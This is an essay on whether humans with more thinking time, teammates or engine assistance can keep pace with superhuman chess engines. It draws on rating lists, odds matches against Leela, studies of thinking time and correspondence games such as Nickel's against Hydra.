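# Can groups of people with unlimited time keep pace with superhuman game engines?

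## The question and the size of the gap between people and engines

A chess engine is a program that evaluates chess positions and chooses moves. The strongest chess and Go programs now beat every human player under normal conditions. In chess, the change took about ten years. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, beat IBM's machine Deep Blue in 1996 and lost the rematch, 3½–2½, in 1997. Top players could still draw matches against the best programs for a few years after that. In 2006, Deep Fritz, a commercial program on an ordinary computer, beat the reigning champion, Vladimir Kramnik, 4–2, and serious matches without a handicap largely stopped. The change was faster in Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players of his generation, 4–1 in March 2016, and Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, 3–0 in May 2017.

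Each of those matches put one person against one machine with a clock running. People can also take days for a move instead of minutes. They can play in groups, from a small team of grandmasters to a crowd of thousands voting on every move. And they can use tools, especially engines of their own. How much of the gap does each of these close? Could any amount of time and any number of teammates let people without an engine keep pace with one?

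Whether people can keep pace with engines depends heavily on which of three tasks they are doing. In unaided play, people find the moves themselves, perhaps with books, notes and a spare board for analysis, but without an engine. In engine-assisted play, an engine proposes moves and people decide what to do with them. In judging, people only assess whether a move someone else has found is good. Judging a move may or may not be much easier than finding it, so success at one of these tasks is weak evidence about the others. Kasparov, Kramnik, Lee and Ke all played unaided, and the gap is easiest to measure in unaided play by individuals.

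An AI system is narrowly superhuman if it is better than the best people at one kind of task but not at everything. Chess engines are one of the purest examples because they can only play chess. They matter outside chess because people increasingly have to check the work of AI systems that are better than them in a particular area. Games like chess are a good way to test how that might go, since the rules are fixed, both sides see the whole board, and the result is clear. An experimenter can give the human side more time, more people or an extra piece, and use the score to measure how much it helps.

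There is also a limit to how well anyone can play chess. Most experts expect that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, the human side can draw against a stronger engine by getting through the game without a losing mistake. That is easier than matching the engine's skill, and more time or more people might help.

### How an engine chooses a move

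An engine searches and evaluates. From the current position it tries moves, then replies to those moves, then replies to the replies, dropping lines that look hopeless along the way. At the end of each line it gives the position a number, in units of a pawn, for how well one side stands. It then plays the move that leaves it best off *assuming the opponent answers as well as possible*. (That assumption turns out to matter a great deal in handicap games.)

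Programmers used to write the evaluation rules by hand. Today the evaluation is done by a neural network, a large mathematical function whose internal numbers come from training on examples. The developers of Stockfish, which usually wins the engine championships, trained version 19 on hundreds of billions of positions, all scored with a network from a rival engine, Leela Chess Zero. Pohl (2026), in *Stefan Pohl Computer Chess*, measured Stockfish's speed at about 500,000 positions a second on a single processor thread of a notebook computer. Leela uses a network that needs more computation and looks at far fewer positions.

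### Ratings, and why the two scales don't meet

Chess players measure strength with the Elo rating, a number calculated from results. If a player's rating is D points below the opponent's, the formula predicts an average score per game of

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)),

where a win counts 1 and a draw ½. Take a gap of 400 points. Then 10^(400/400) is 10, and the weaker player should score 1/11, or about 0.09: nine points from a hundred games. At 800 points the expected score is 1/101, or about 0.01. That is one point in a hundred games, which in practice would probably mean two draws and 98 losses.

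In December 2026 Magnus Carlsen still led the human rating list of FIDE, the international chess federation, with 2804, according to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026). Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura were 12 points behind. Stockfish 19, released in September, was rated 3905 on Pohl's list in November. If the two lists were directly comparable, the formula would give Carlsen, 1101 points lower, about one point in 570 games.

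The subtraction means very little, because Elo ratings measure only differences between players in one pool, linked by games against each other or through a chain of common opponents. Adding 500 points to everyone in the pool would leave every prediction unchanged, so somebody has to choose a reference point. Pohl sets Stockfish 19 at 3905 and calculates the other engines' ratings from there. Tying the engine scale to the human one would require people and engines to play each other regularly on equal terms, which they stopped doing years ago. Pohl acknowledges this by calling the numbers "Celo", for computer Elo, because they have no realistic human equivalent.

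The rating scale is somewhat arbitrary. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, posted ratings from a long-running group of volunteer engine testers. The same program, Stockfish 18, is rated 4093 on one of the group's lists and 3829 on another. Both lists cover chess with shuffled starting positions, though the shuffling rules differ. Against Carlsen's rating of 2804, the first number means he would be expected to score one point in about 1,670 games, and the second means one point in about 370. Neither figure is a reliable estimate of his real chances.

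Differences within a list are more trustworthy, although they also depend on the conditions. The Stockfish developers report a gain of up to 44 points from version 18 to version 19, while Pohl, using a different clock and different openings, finds a gain of 30. Draws also distort the differences, because they are very common between sides this strong, and Pohl has to start the games from openings chosen to prevent them.

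So the ratings clearly show that engines are far ahead, but not exactly how far. Two other methods are meant to measure the gap more precisely. One is to compare people's moves with an engine's, and the other is to give the human a head start and see who wins.

### Average error per move

The first measure of the gap is the average error per move, which doesn't require a match between people and engines. At each position in a finished game, an engine evaluates its own preferred move and the move the player made. The difference between the two evaluations, in pawns, is the player's error on that move, and the average error is the mean over a game or an event. Chess sites usually call it average centipawn loss, where a centipawn is a hundredth of a pawn.

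In *AI-powered mechanisms as judges*, Anbarci and Ismail (2024) used Stockfish 16 to analyze roughly 25,000 moves from world championship matches between 1910 and 2018, to propose a new way of breaking ties. In the 2018 match, where all twelve classical games were drawn, Carlsen's average error was 4.13 centipawns and Caruana's was 4.24. Each gave away about a twenty-fifth of a pawn per move, or a little over two pawns a game. Emanuel Lasker, defending the title in 1910, gave away about fifteen pawns a game by the same measure. The method is appealing because it can compare players who never met, including players a century apart, or a crowd with a champion.

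However, Anbarci and Ismail point out that a player can improve the average by dragging out a dead drawn position, where nearly every move is harmless, so they prefer the total number of pawns lost.

A deeper difficulty is that the errors are measured with an engine, Stockfish 16, so an error of zero means only that the player agreed with Stockfish 16 everywhere. It is rated 94 points below Stockfish 19 on Pohl's list, so it must misjudge some positions, and a player who saw further in one of them would be marked as making a mistake. This hardly matters for ordinary human play, where most errors are large enough for any strong engine to detect. It matters much more when the players are close to engine strength, because a good part of their measured error may then be disagreement with Stockfish 16 rather than bad moves.

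The measure also does not account for how difficult a move makes the game for the opponent. Of two moves with equal evaluations, one can lead to a quiet position and the other to a position where mistakes are easy to make.

### Handicap games

Chess players have long used odds to even out games between players of unequal strength: the stronger side starts with something missing. The size of the handicap that makes the contest even directly measures the gap between the two sides, without a shared rating scale.

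One way to handicap an engine is to give it less time than its opponent. In 2020 the Stockfish developers estimated that version 11, running on four processor cores, could play as well as the human champion with a thousandth of the champion's time. If the champion had two hours, the engine would have about seven seconds for the whole game. This was an estimate rather than a match result, and Stockfish has had eight major releases since then.

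More often, the handicap is a missing piece. The blogger titotal describes a home experiment of this kind in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* From an online rating, titotal estimated a FIDE rating of about 1100, roughly that of a casual player. The Elo formula gives such a player one chance in 1.3 million against Stockfish 14, which has an estimated rating of 3549, though titotal adds that the formula is crude for gaps this large. With Stockfish missing its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten. With two bishops missing, titotal won two games and lost two. With a rook missing, titotal lost about twenty games in a row, then drew one, and played some thirty more before the first win. With only a knight missing, titotal lost every time.

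titotal won by avoiding gross blunders and trading pieces at every opportunity. A queen is conventionally worth nine points, so titotal began with 39 points of material against Stockfish's 30. Once all the bishops and knights are traded, the count is 27 against 18, which is a lead of 50 per cent instead of 30, and far fewer tactical tricks remain. An extra rook was less useful because it starts in the corner and takes a long time to join the game. Until it does, the human is playing Stockfish on roughly level terms.

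titotal had a larger point in mind, which was that superior intelligence doesn't guarantee victory against superior resources. As a general statement that is hard to dispute; an engine with a bare king will lose to anybody. But the experiment has a serious flaw as a measure of *where* the balance lies. Stockfish's developers built it for normal chess, and it picks its moves on the assumption that the opponent will find the best reply. A queen down, that assumption is ruinous. Every line looks lost, and the engine tends towards whichever one loses most slowly against perfect defence. A human master giving odds to a beginner does something else: keeps pieces on the board, makes a mess, and waits for the beginner to go wrong.

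Since then volunteers on the Leela project have built versions that play in roughly this way. They began with a setting called contempt, which makes the engine treat its opponent as the weaker player, and then trained networks specially for starting with pieces missing. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler explains that in odds chess the best moves matter much less than keeping up the tension, and that Leela often has to accept an even worse position, for instance by sacrificing another pawn or two, in order to create winning chances. (An engine computing Leela's average error per move would mark all of this down as bad play.)

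Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) gives two results at knight odds that come close to a before-and-after test of the special training. In March 2024 the grandmaster David Navara beat a version with a general-purpose network. That December, Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost identical, lost clearly to the specially trained version at the same speed. The players were different and the samples are small, but the swing is big. Leela Chess Zero's *fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports that the trained network had also beaten the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman in slower games, with 14 wins, 2 losses and 2 draws.

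The project then moved on to longer games and larger handicaps. Joel Benjamin, IBM's grandmaster consultant for the 1997 Deep Blue match, played eight games against Leela at knight odds with an hour on the clock. Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster who looks after the Leela odds bots, gave the final score in the forum discussion *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025). Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes a November 2025 event in which Israeli club players and masters played full-length tournament games at rook odds. In March 2026, Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to finish ahead of Leela in blitz at queen-for-knight odds. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) lists the results.

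In the table, "3+2" means three minutes for the whole game plus two seconds for each move. The scores are from the human side.

| Handicap | Clock | Human side | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight, general network | 3+2 | Navara | 4½–1½ | Leela Chess Zero |
| Knight | 3+2 | Liang | 2–8 | Leela Chess Zero |
| Knight | 3+2 | Caruana | ½–8½ | Blass |
| Knight | 15+10 | Lenderman | 3–15 | Leela Chess Zero |
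| Knight | 60+30 | Benjamin | 4½–3½ | Blass |
| Rook | mostly 3+2 | Grandmasters in the world top 50 | 14½–44½ | Leela Chess Zero |
| Rook | 90+30 | 17 players rated 1900 to 2463 | 9–22 | Leela Chess Zero |
| Queen for knight | 3+1 | Jeffery Xiong | 20–14 | Leela Chess Zero |

Of the dozen or so grandmasters and international masters (the next title down) who tried the 3+1 blitz challenge, only Xiong won more games than he lost. The runner-up lost 25–32. Beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average. Players had to turn an enormous advantage into checkmate with almost no time left, against an opponent that kept making this difficult.

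These results cast serious doubt on the threshold in titotal's experiment. With an extra queen, a casual player could beat Stockfish nine times in ten, whereas Leela Chess Zero's Jerusalem report says a player needs to be close to international master strength just to break even with the queen-odds bot in blitz. The two tests aren't quite alike, since titotal mentions no clock. Still, the same nominal handicap was comfortable for an amateur against Stockfish and barely enough for a professional against the Leela bot, mostly because the bot had been trained to play at queen odds. Handicap results therefore give only a lower limit on the gap, since better bots may follow.

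Thinking time matters nearly as much as the extra knight. Caruana, then the world's number two, managed one draw in nine blitz games with an extra knight. Benjamin, with a FIDE rating of 2473, won his match with the same advantage and an hour to think. Leela Chess Zero's earlier post, *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess*, explains that extra time helps the weaker player much more than the side giving odds. Benjamin also got almost all of the extra time in his match, because Leela was limited to 20,000 positions a move, later 30,000, and spent only a second or so on each move.

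The rook-odds games allow a rough estimate of how much the extra time helped. In Jerusalem, Leela scored 22 points out of 31 against opponents with an average rating of 2166. By the Elo formula, a score of 0.71 corresponds to an advantage of 155 points, so Leela performed at 2321. The same calculation gives 2909 for its blitz games against top-50 grandmasters. Leela Chess Zero concludes that slow play is worth about 600 points to a strong human at these odds, somewhat above the usual estimate of 500. That may be a little high, because the two groups of opponents were very different and Leela tends to perform better against stronger players, who turn down the early draws that weaker ones accept. Many of the untitled players in Jerusalem were also teenagers whose ratings probably lagged behind their strength. Against the titled players alone, Leela performed at 2417, which would reduce the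 difference to about 490.

Even with 90 minutes and an extra rook, players had very little room for error. Nobody in Jerusalem won a rook-odds game with an accuracy below 97 per cent, and some players lost with 90 to 92 per cent. These figures use the accuracy scale of the chess site Lichess, which is again based on an engine's evaluations.

The Leela Chess Zero project now estimates that in slow games a player needs a rating of about 2400 to break even with rook odds and about 2600 with knight odds. Carlsen is rated about 200 points above the knight-odds figure, so if the estimate is right, the formula gives him an expected score of about 76 per cent with an extra knight at tournament pace. In slow chess, then, the best human player is less than a knight behind this version of Leela when it runs at blitz speed on a home computer. In three-minute games a knight is far from enough, and most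 of the world's top fifty would need more than a rook.

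## What more thinking time gives a single player

The odds games against Leela suggest that going from three-minute games to tournament pace, about three minutes a move, is worth about 500 or 600 rating points to a strong player. If more time kept adding points at that rate, a player with hours or days for each move would eventually catch up with the engines. Whether the gains continue depends on which mistakes the extra time removes.

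### How people use their time

A player usually starts by choosing a few moves that look worth considering, called candidate moves. The player then calculates each one by picturing the move, the opponent's best reply and an answer to that reply, continuing until the position is calm enough to judge. After comparing the resulting positions, the player picks a move and, if there is time, checks the board again for anything obvious, such as an undefended piece. The Soviet grandmaster Alexander Kotov turned this routine into a training method in *Think Like a Grandmaster*, which told readers to list every candidate before calculating any of them. According to Exeter Chess Club's *Chess and Psychology*, the book describes how Kotov went from being one of the less successful strong players to becoming a grandmaster.

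A player's candidate moves come mostly from memory. *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess* (Gobet, 2003) describes a computer model of a human player in which 150,000 stored patterns represent a grandmaster's experience. Only 15 per cent of the moves the model considers come from general rules of thumb, and the rest come from familiar patterns. In the 1940s, the psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that world-class players didn't consider many more moves than weaker experts, but reached the promising ones much sooner. De Groot thought that Max Euwe, a world champion, understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes.

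Extra time helps most with errors of calculation. A player who has miscounted a series of captures, or overlooked a check at the end of it, can go through the line again and find the mistake. Extra time helps much less when the player never thought of the right move, since players naturally use it to look deeper into the moves they are already considering. Misjudged positions are also hard to correct. Suppose a line ends in a rook endgame a pawn down, and the player thinks this lost position is a draw. Rechecking the moves that lead there won't help. Calculating further would, but the loss may not become visible for another thirty moves.

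In an experiment described in *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?* (2022), players chose moves in tactical positions, where something concrete happens soon, and strategic ones, where the consequences are long-term. The weaker players were more vulnerable in the tactical positions, especially under time pressure.

### The same players at different speeds

In 2003 the psychologists Chabris and Hearst compared grandmasters' mistakes in fast and slow games. The fast games came from six editions of a tournament in Monaco, where the players averaged less than 30 seconds a move. Some of these were ordinary rapid games, and in others the players could not see the board. The slow games were classical games between the same players, at about three minutes a move. Chabris and Hearst used a chess program to find the blunders, which generally meant moves at least 1.5 pawns worse than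 the program's choice.

Gobet, replying to their paper, reports that the grandmasters made 5.02 blunders per 1,000 moves in classical games, 6.85 in rapid games and 7.63 in blindfold games. The classical rate was statistically different from the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other. At 40 moves a game, a grandmaster blundered about once every five classical games and once every three or four rapid games.

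Chabris and Hearst considered the decline substantial, but Gobet disagrees. Cutting the time to less than a sixth raised the number of blunders by only 36.5 per cent. Gobet would expect a much larger increase if good moves came mainly from looking ahead and players looked at positions in proportion to the time they had. He also points out that one blunder can make another more likely, and that a few players may have made most of them, which undermines the statistical test. Both sides agree that less time means worse moves. However, a threshold of 1.5 pawns catches only gross mistakes, and top players lose more games through small errors that add up, so the blunder count leaves out much of what a person would need to improve against an engine.

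Moxley, Ericsson and colleagues (2012), in *The role of intuition and deliberative thinking in experts' superior tactical decision-making*, studied single moves instead of whole games. They showed expert players complex positions and varied how long the players could deliberate, to compare first choices with considered ones. The players did better when they deliberated, as eSchool News' *Is the power of intuition overrated?* (2012) reports. Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, cite this experiment among several in which both experts and novices tended to find better moves with more time.

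Burns (2004), in *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*, found that results in blitz, with less than 5 per cent of the normal time, accounted for up to 81 per cent of the variation in players' ratings. This finding is about how players rank against each other, so it doesn't show that extra time hardly matters. If everyone played 500 points worse in blitz, the ranking would be the same.

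Gobet and Simon (1996), in *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, examined matches in which Garry Kasparov played four to eight members of a national team at once. He performed only slightly below his usual rating. But van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas (2007), in *The effects of time pressure on chess skill*, question whether the drop was slight. It was 100 points, which would have taken Kasparov from first in the world to around tenth. The estimate is also imprecise because his results varied a lot from match to match.

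In Van Harreveld and colleagues' own data, the difference between two players' ratings predicted the result less well as time limits got shorter, both on an online chess server and in world championship matches. The stronger players' advantage therefore shrank in faster games. It should have grown if they relied mainly on instant recognition, because having less time would have hurt them less than their opponents. Fast games may just be more random, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that experts have little use for slow calculation.

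### Why long thinks often end in bad moves

Within a single game, moves that take longer tend to be worse. Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2022), in *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions*, studied 80,359 moves from 1,592 tournament games between players rated at least 2500. They left out each player's first fifteen moves, which are often memorized, and checked whether the later ones matched Stockfish 14's first choice. The chance of a match fell by about 2.3 percentage points with each extra minute of thought.

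Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, finds a similar pattern with a different measure. His "intrinsic performance rating" compares a player's moves with an engine's and converts the quality of the player's moves into an Elo rating, using games by players with known ratings. In *A Statistical Spectroscope for Fair Play and Growing Minds* (2025), he applied it to players rated 2000 to 2200 at a world championship for senior teams. They played like someone rated 2860 on moves made within 30 seconds, and like someone rated 1460 on moves that took five to ten minutes. Eight-year-olds at another championship scored 2170 on moves made within 30 seconds and 650 on those that took five to ten minutes.

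This does not mean that people should think less. Players recapture a piece in two seconds because the move is obvious, and they think for ten minutes because they are in trouble or can't decide, so the hardest positions get the most time. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson et al., 2016) measured difficulty without relying on an engine's evaluation. It used endgame tablebases, which give the perfect result and moves for every position with few pieces. Blunders were more closely related to the difficulty of the position than to the player's skill or the time available.

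Players also seem to know roughly when thinking longer will help. Russek and colleagues compared the moves Stockfish chose after a shallow search and after a deeper one in 12.5 million Lichess games. People thought longer when the deeper search found a better move, and the effect was larger among stronger players. In ten-minute games, players spent about 6.7 seconds more on a move when searching deeper would raise their chance of winning by 40 percentage points than when it would make no difference.

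Once difficulty is accounted for, the benefit of time reappears. Sunde and colleagues compared positions of similar difficulty on which players had spent the same time. In these, an extra hour left on the clock went with a chance of finding Stockfish's move that was about 3.6 points higher. Regan's seniors, who played at a level of 2175 overall, dropped to 1540 when they had three minutes or less left, in positions of average difficulty. (With only 633 such moves, the margin of error is 280 points.)

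Sunde and colleagues also found that long thinking was less useful for finding the best move in complicated positions. This could be because players in those positions were missing the right move or misjudging the outcome. But the pattern reversed when the researchers measured errors in pawns, so it is weak evidence.

### The gain from each doubling

Comparing whole games at different time limits avoids most of this problem, because the organizer sets the limit and the player can't reserve the longer one for hard positions. It also makes the benefit of extra time easy to measure, as the number of rating points a player gains each time thinking time doubles.

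Regan uses classical games, with 150 minutes for 60 moves, as a baseline. Players' moves were about 240 points worse in rapid games, with 25 minutes for 60 moves, and 575 points worse in blitz, with five minutes. Both figures have a margin of error of about 25 points. Going from blitz to classical multiplies the time by 30, which is 4.9 doublings, so the average gain is 117 points per doubling. The rook-odds games against Leela suggest a similar gain, between 107 and 131 points.

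Individual players can differ from the average. Carlsen and Caruana settled the 2018 world championship in rapid games, with about a quarter of the usual time. Regan (2018), in *A Tiebreak Win and the Problem of Draws*, measured Caruana's play in those games at 2575, which is below his normal rating by an amount typical for rapid. He measured Carlsen's at 2945, above his normal rating, although three games are too few to measure this well.

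Engines also play better with more time. John Kominek, an engine tester, gives an example in the forum discussion *Real engine ELO* (De Billoëz, 2026). Stockfish 11, searching 537 million positions a move, played 648 games against a copy of itself that searched half as many. It won 122, drew 487 and lost 39, which corresponds to a gain of 45 Elo points.

| Comparison | Doublings | Points gained | Points per doubling | Source |
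|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, blitz to rapid | 2.3 | 335 | 144 | Regan |
| People, rapid to classical | 2.6 | 240 | 93 | Regan |
| Kasparov, about six opponents to one | 2.6 | about 100 | about 39 | van Harreveld and colleagues |
| Stockfish 11, 268 to 537 million positions | 1 | 45 | 45 | De Billoëz |

(The Kasparov row assumes that six opponents left him a sixth of the time for each move.)

The gain from extra thinking time shrinks as the time grows, for both people and engines. Adam Hair, another tester, says in the forum thread *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?* that every test posted there shows this for engines. This is largely because engines with more time draw more of their games, so even a real improvement in play changes few results. Perfect play also limits how much an engine can improve. If a top engine could score a quarter of the points against a perfect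 player, the Elo formula would put perfect play only about 190 points above it.

Kominek's tests also show that these gains can be misleading. He rated Stockfish versions by playing each one against itself at different search lengths. The ratings of versions 10 and 11 rose past 4000 with no sign of levelling off, while those of versions 12 to 15.1, which use neural networks, levelled off at around 3600. Yet Kominek says version 15.1 would easily beat version 10 if both searched equally long. The newer versions could avoid losing from some of the starting positions every time, even against a copy with more time, so the extra time could raise a copy's rating only so far.

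### Extrapolating to days per move

How long would a person need to think to catch up? If the gap is G points and each doubling is worth g points, the person needs G/g doublings, so

time per move = 3 minutes × 2^(G/g).

The real gap is unknown, but 800 points is a reasonable starting figure. If each doubling of thinking time adds 50 points, closing the gap takes 16 doublings. Three minutes a move becomes about 136 days, and the player's moves in a 40-move game would take 15 years. If each doubling adds 100 points, closing the gap takes eight doublings, or about 13 hours a move. The table also includes the nominal gap of 1,101 points between Carlsen and Stockfish 19.

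| Gap | Points per doubling | Doublings | Time per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 100 | 8 | 13 hours |
| 800 | 50 | 16 | 136 days |
| 1,101 | 100 | 11 | 4 days |
| 1,101 | 50 | 22 | 24 years |

Regan's measurements suggest that the gain shrinks with each doubling of thinking time, whereas the numbers above are based on a constant gain. His figures cover about five doublings, up to tournament pace, and the gain per doubling falls from 144 points to 93 over that range. If it kept falling by about 16 per cent each time, the next doubling would add 67 points and the one after that 56. All the later gains together would come to about 400 points, so a player 800 points behind would never catch up.

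But this calculation is very sensitive to the measured loss. In his 2018 post, Regan gives preliminary results for the same rapid time limit that put the loss at 280 to 290 points instead of 240. With a loss of 285, the gain shrinks by only 5 per cent per doubling, the later gains add up to about 2,000 points, and two days a move would be enough to close the 800-point gap, which would never close with a loss of 240.

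Another estimate supports the pessimistic curve. Greg Shahade, an international master, estimates that cutting classical time by 25 to 30 per cent would lower a player's rating by about 30 points, and Regan thinks that is about right. That implies 60 to 70 points per doubling of time near tournament pace, where the optimistic curve would give about 100. Shahade's figure is an informed guess, though, and matches played at days per move are a better test than any curve.

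These estimates also assume that the engine's time stays fixed. If both sides get more time, the gap shrinks only by the difference between their gains. If each doubling adds 100 points for the person and 50 for the engine, the 800-point gap shrinks by 50 points per doubling, and the person again needs 136 days a move instead of 13 hours to close it. If both gain 50 points per doubling, the gap stays at 800.

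### Do people gain more than engines?

Some evidence suggests that people gain more from extra thinking time than engines do. In the 1990s, programs beat leading grandmasters at blitz before they could beat them in slow games. Measured gains are also larger for people, at 93 rating points per doubling of thinking time as they approach tournament pace, compared with 45 for Stockfish 11 at long searches.

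However, those two figures measure different things. Regan's points describe the quality of people's moves on the human rating scale, while Stockfish's come from its results against itself, and three quarters of those games were draws. An engine may therefore find much more in a position with extra time but gain few points. Aaron Munn, another participant in De Billoëz's discussion, argues that going from blitz to rapid helps engines a lot more than people, because engines can use the time to search unpromising lines and find hidden resources, including moves a person would never have considered.

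Van Harreveld and colleagues found that, among people, the better player's advantage grows when *both* players have more time, which is also discouraging for the human side. If that held between people and engines, slowing the game down for both would help the engine. The human successes in slow odds games don't contradict this, because the human got nearly all of the extra time.

### One person with a board and unlimited time

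In principle, unlimited time is enough for one person to match a chess engine. Chess is finite, so a person who never tired or made a mistake could work backwards from every possible final position and play perfectly. The same person could also carry out Stockfish's calculations by hand. But Stockfish examines about 500,000 positions a second even on a notebook computer. Someone who evaluated one position a minute, eight hours a day, would need almost three years to do one second of its work. If they got one evaluation in a thousand wrong, they would make 500 mistakes in that time.

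Someone with unlimited time could instead write a chess program and let it choose the moves. That would probably work, but the person would no longer be playing unaided.

Gobet is pessimistic about a real person thinking in the ordinary way. Computers can make up for a lack of knowledge by searching more, but people can't, because there are too many positions and the human mind can only handle a few at a time. An analysis board and written notes would help with that limit. The board may matter less than the notes, at least for grandmasters, since those in Monaco made only slightly more blunders when they couldn't see the pieces, though they may have played more cautiously in those games. Notes let a player build an analysis over weeks without having to remember it, but the player still has to decide which moves to analyze and how good the resulting positions are.

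The best argument for the human is that weeks of analysis can also teach the player something. A player with a month for one move could study the doubtful rook endgame, try it from both sides, and discover that it is lost. That would correct an error of judgement that rechecking the calculation could not. But the player would first have to suspect that the judgement was wrong, with nobody stronger to point it out.

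## Players with days per move against chess engines

Correspondence players exchange moves by post, e-mail or a web server, usually with several days per move. Until the late 1990s, chess programs were too weak to help them much, so their games from before then show what unaided people can do with about as much time as anyone could use.

Those games contain plenty of mistakes. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), Jon Edwards describes running his old games through modern engines just after he won the world correspondence championship. He found serious errors in almost all of them. He was already a strong player in the old days, winning a North American invitational tournament in 1996 with nine more wins than losses. He doesn't say how many errors there were or how large, and some were presumably his opponents'.

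Old tournament results also suggest that players with days per move make losing mistakes. If perfect play leads to a draw, every game that somebody wins contains at least one such mistake. Hans Berliner won the fifth world correspondence championship with twelve more wins than losses, so his opponents in the final made at least twelve losing mistakes despite having days to think.

Finding a winning move could also take very long. In an article in ICCF Amici, the magazine of the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF), the Norwegian player Hans Olav Lahlum describes a postal game against a Canadian, Raymond Stone. Lahlum had never used a program in a correspondence tournament, and had qualified for a world championship semifinal that way. He believed that he had a winning position from the opening, but it took him a whole year to find a tactical way to finish the game. He suspected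 that a strong program would have found one much earlier. His judgement was right from the start, and the slow part was the calculation, which is where extra time should help most. (A year of postal chess is of course much less than a year of thinking.)

When Lahlum put the finished game into the program Fritz, it gave poor strategic advice. He had sacrificed pawns to open lines against the black king, but Fritz repeatedly recommended moves that won back a pawn or kept one. In one variation, it evaluated the position as clearly better for Black until its search reached a line ending in checkmate, then as clearly better for White.

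### Why days per move were supposed to favour people

Many players concluded that humans would stay ahead of computers in slow chess for a long time. Harding (2003), in *How Much Longer Can Man Match the Computer?*, wrote that at correspondence speed a skilful human could "still definitely play stronger than the computer". He had in mind games like Kasparov's win over a version of Fritz that November, in which the centre was blocked and the program had nothing useful to do. But he assumed that the player might use a computer to check the analysis, so his claim wasn't about unaided play.

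Robert Reynolds, then sixth on the ICCF rating list, had offered in 1987 to play any computer for a small stake, at ten moves in 30 days. No computer team had accepted by June 2003, when Alex Dunne's column in Chess Life (2003) explained why a machine would gain so little from the extra time. The number of positions multiplies with each half-move (one move by one side) that a program looks ahead. If a program has k times as much time, and must follow b moves on average in each position, then

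extra depth in half-moves = log k / log b.

Three days is 1,440 times as long as three minutes. With about 35 legal moves in a typical position, the extra time lets a program search only two half-moves deeper. Dunne estimated two or three, which would take a program from seven half-moves to nine or ten.

This underestimates the machine, because real programs drop most lines early. With b = 6 the gain is four half-moves, and with b = 3 it is between six and seven. Even a few half-moves help, since Stockfish 11 gained 45 rating points from one doubling of an already long search. Still, the formula explains why people had hopes. A plan that takes 20 moves to carry out is 40 half-moves long, and a program of that time couldn't search nearly that far even with days of computing.

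### Nickel against six engines

Few people have played a match against a chess engine with days per move. Stephen Ham, an American master, played the programs Fritz and Nimzo by correspondence in about 2000. He became a correspondence grandmaster ten years later (Rizzo 2010, *Stephen Ham Earns ICCF GM Title*). The best-documented matches are two that Arno Nickel, a correspondence grandmaster from Berlin, played between 2003 and 2005.

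In the first, which began on 1 October 2003, Nickel played six engines at once on the server Chessfriend.com, with White in three games and Black in three. The engines played under the names of planets, and he didn't know which was which. mjf (2004) lists Chess Tiger, Fritz, Hiarcs, Junior and Shredder among them, and the sixth was The King, the engine in the program Chessmaster.

The engines won 3½–2½. A user's list from August 2005 on *Arno Nickel*, the player's page at Chessgames.com, shows one win for Nickel, three draws and two losses. When Nickel wrote *Das Fernschach lebt* ("Correspondence chess lives"), he was behind 3½–1½ with one game unfinished. That game, which must have been his win against Deep Shredder, had reached move 43 after fifteen months, or roughly ten days for each pair of moves.

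Nickel had access to computers for his analysis, and each engine had an operator with a powerful machine. The operator gave full attention to a single game and could use some chess knowledge to get the most out of the program. Nickel blames himself for much of the result. He wanted to win 4½–1½ and took unsound risks trying to do so, while also playing about 25 other correspondence games and working full time. These explanations deserve some suspicion because he lost, but he also admits that one of his plans failed. In two games he deliberately steered into odd, artificial positions, expecting the engines to play them badly, and the engines coped. On the other hand, none of the six games reached a complicated endgame, where many people thought the human had the best chances.

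### Nickel and Adams against Hydra

Hydra was a chess machine in Abu Dhabi that combined a cluster of ordinary processors with special chess hardware. Starting in September 2004, Nickel played two games against it, one with each colour, and won both. Each side had 20 days for the game plus two days for every move. A third game, against a faster version, ended in a draw in December 2005.

Between those games, in June 2005, Hydra played the English grandmaster Michael Adams, then seventh in the world, over the board in London. Adams scored half a point in six games.

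| Human | Engine and hardware | Time | Human used engines? | Games | Human's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nickel | Six engines on the operators' fast computers | About ten days per pair of moves | Had access to them | 6 | 2½–3½ |
| Nickel | Hydra, 16 processors, about 40 million positions a second | 20 days plus 2 days a move | Yes | 2 | 2–0 |
| Nickel | Hydra, 32 processors, about 200 million positions a second | Five months for the game | Yes | 1 | ½–½ |
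| Adams | Hydra, 32 processors, about 200 million positions a second | Tournament pace | No | 6 | ½–5½ |

Nickel's over-the-board rating was around 2100, more than 600 points below Adams's 2741, yet he won against Hydra, which beat Adams decisively. Slow play alone doesn't explain this, because Nickel also had engines. He said so in ChessBase's *GM Arno Nickel* (2005), and pointed out that correspondence players have full access to them. He called his first win over Hydra a model of "advanced chess", meaning a person and an engine working together, and thought that neither could have solved the game's problems without the other.

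Extra time alone was probably not enough for Nickel to match Hydra. Going from three minutes a move to two and a half days is about ten doublings. Even at an optimistic 100 rating points per doubling, a player rated 2100 would reach about 3100. Hydra's score against Adams corresponds to a rating of nearly 3160 at tournament pace, and Hydra also had days per move against Nickel, although on slower hardware. Nickel may have analyzed better at home than his over-the-board rating suggests, and six games are a small sample, but his engines probably contributed a lot.

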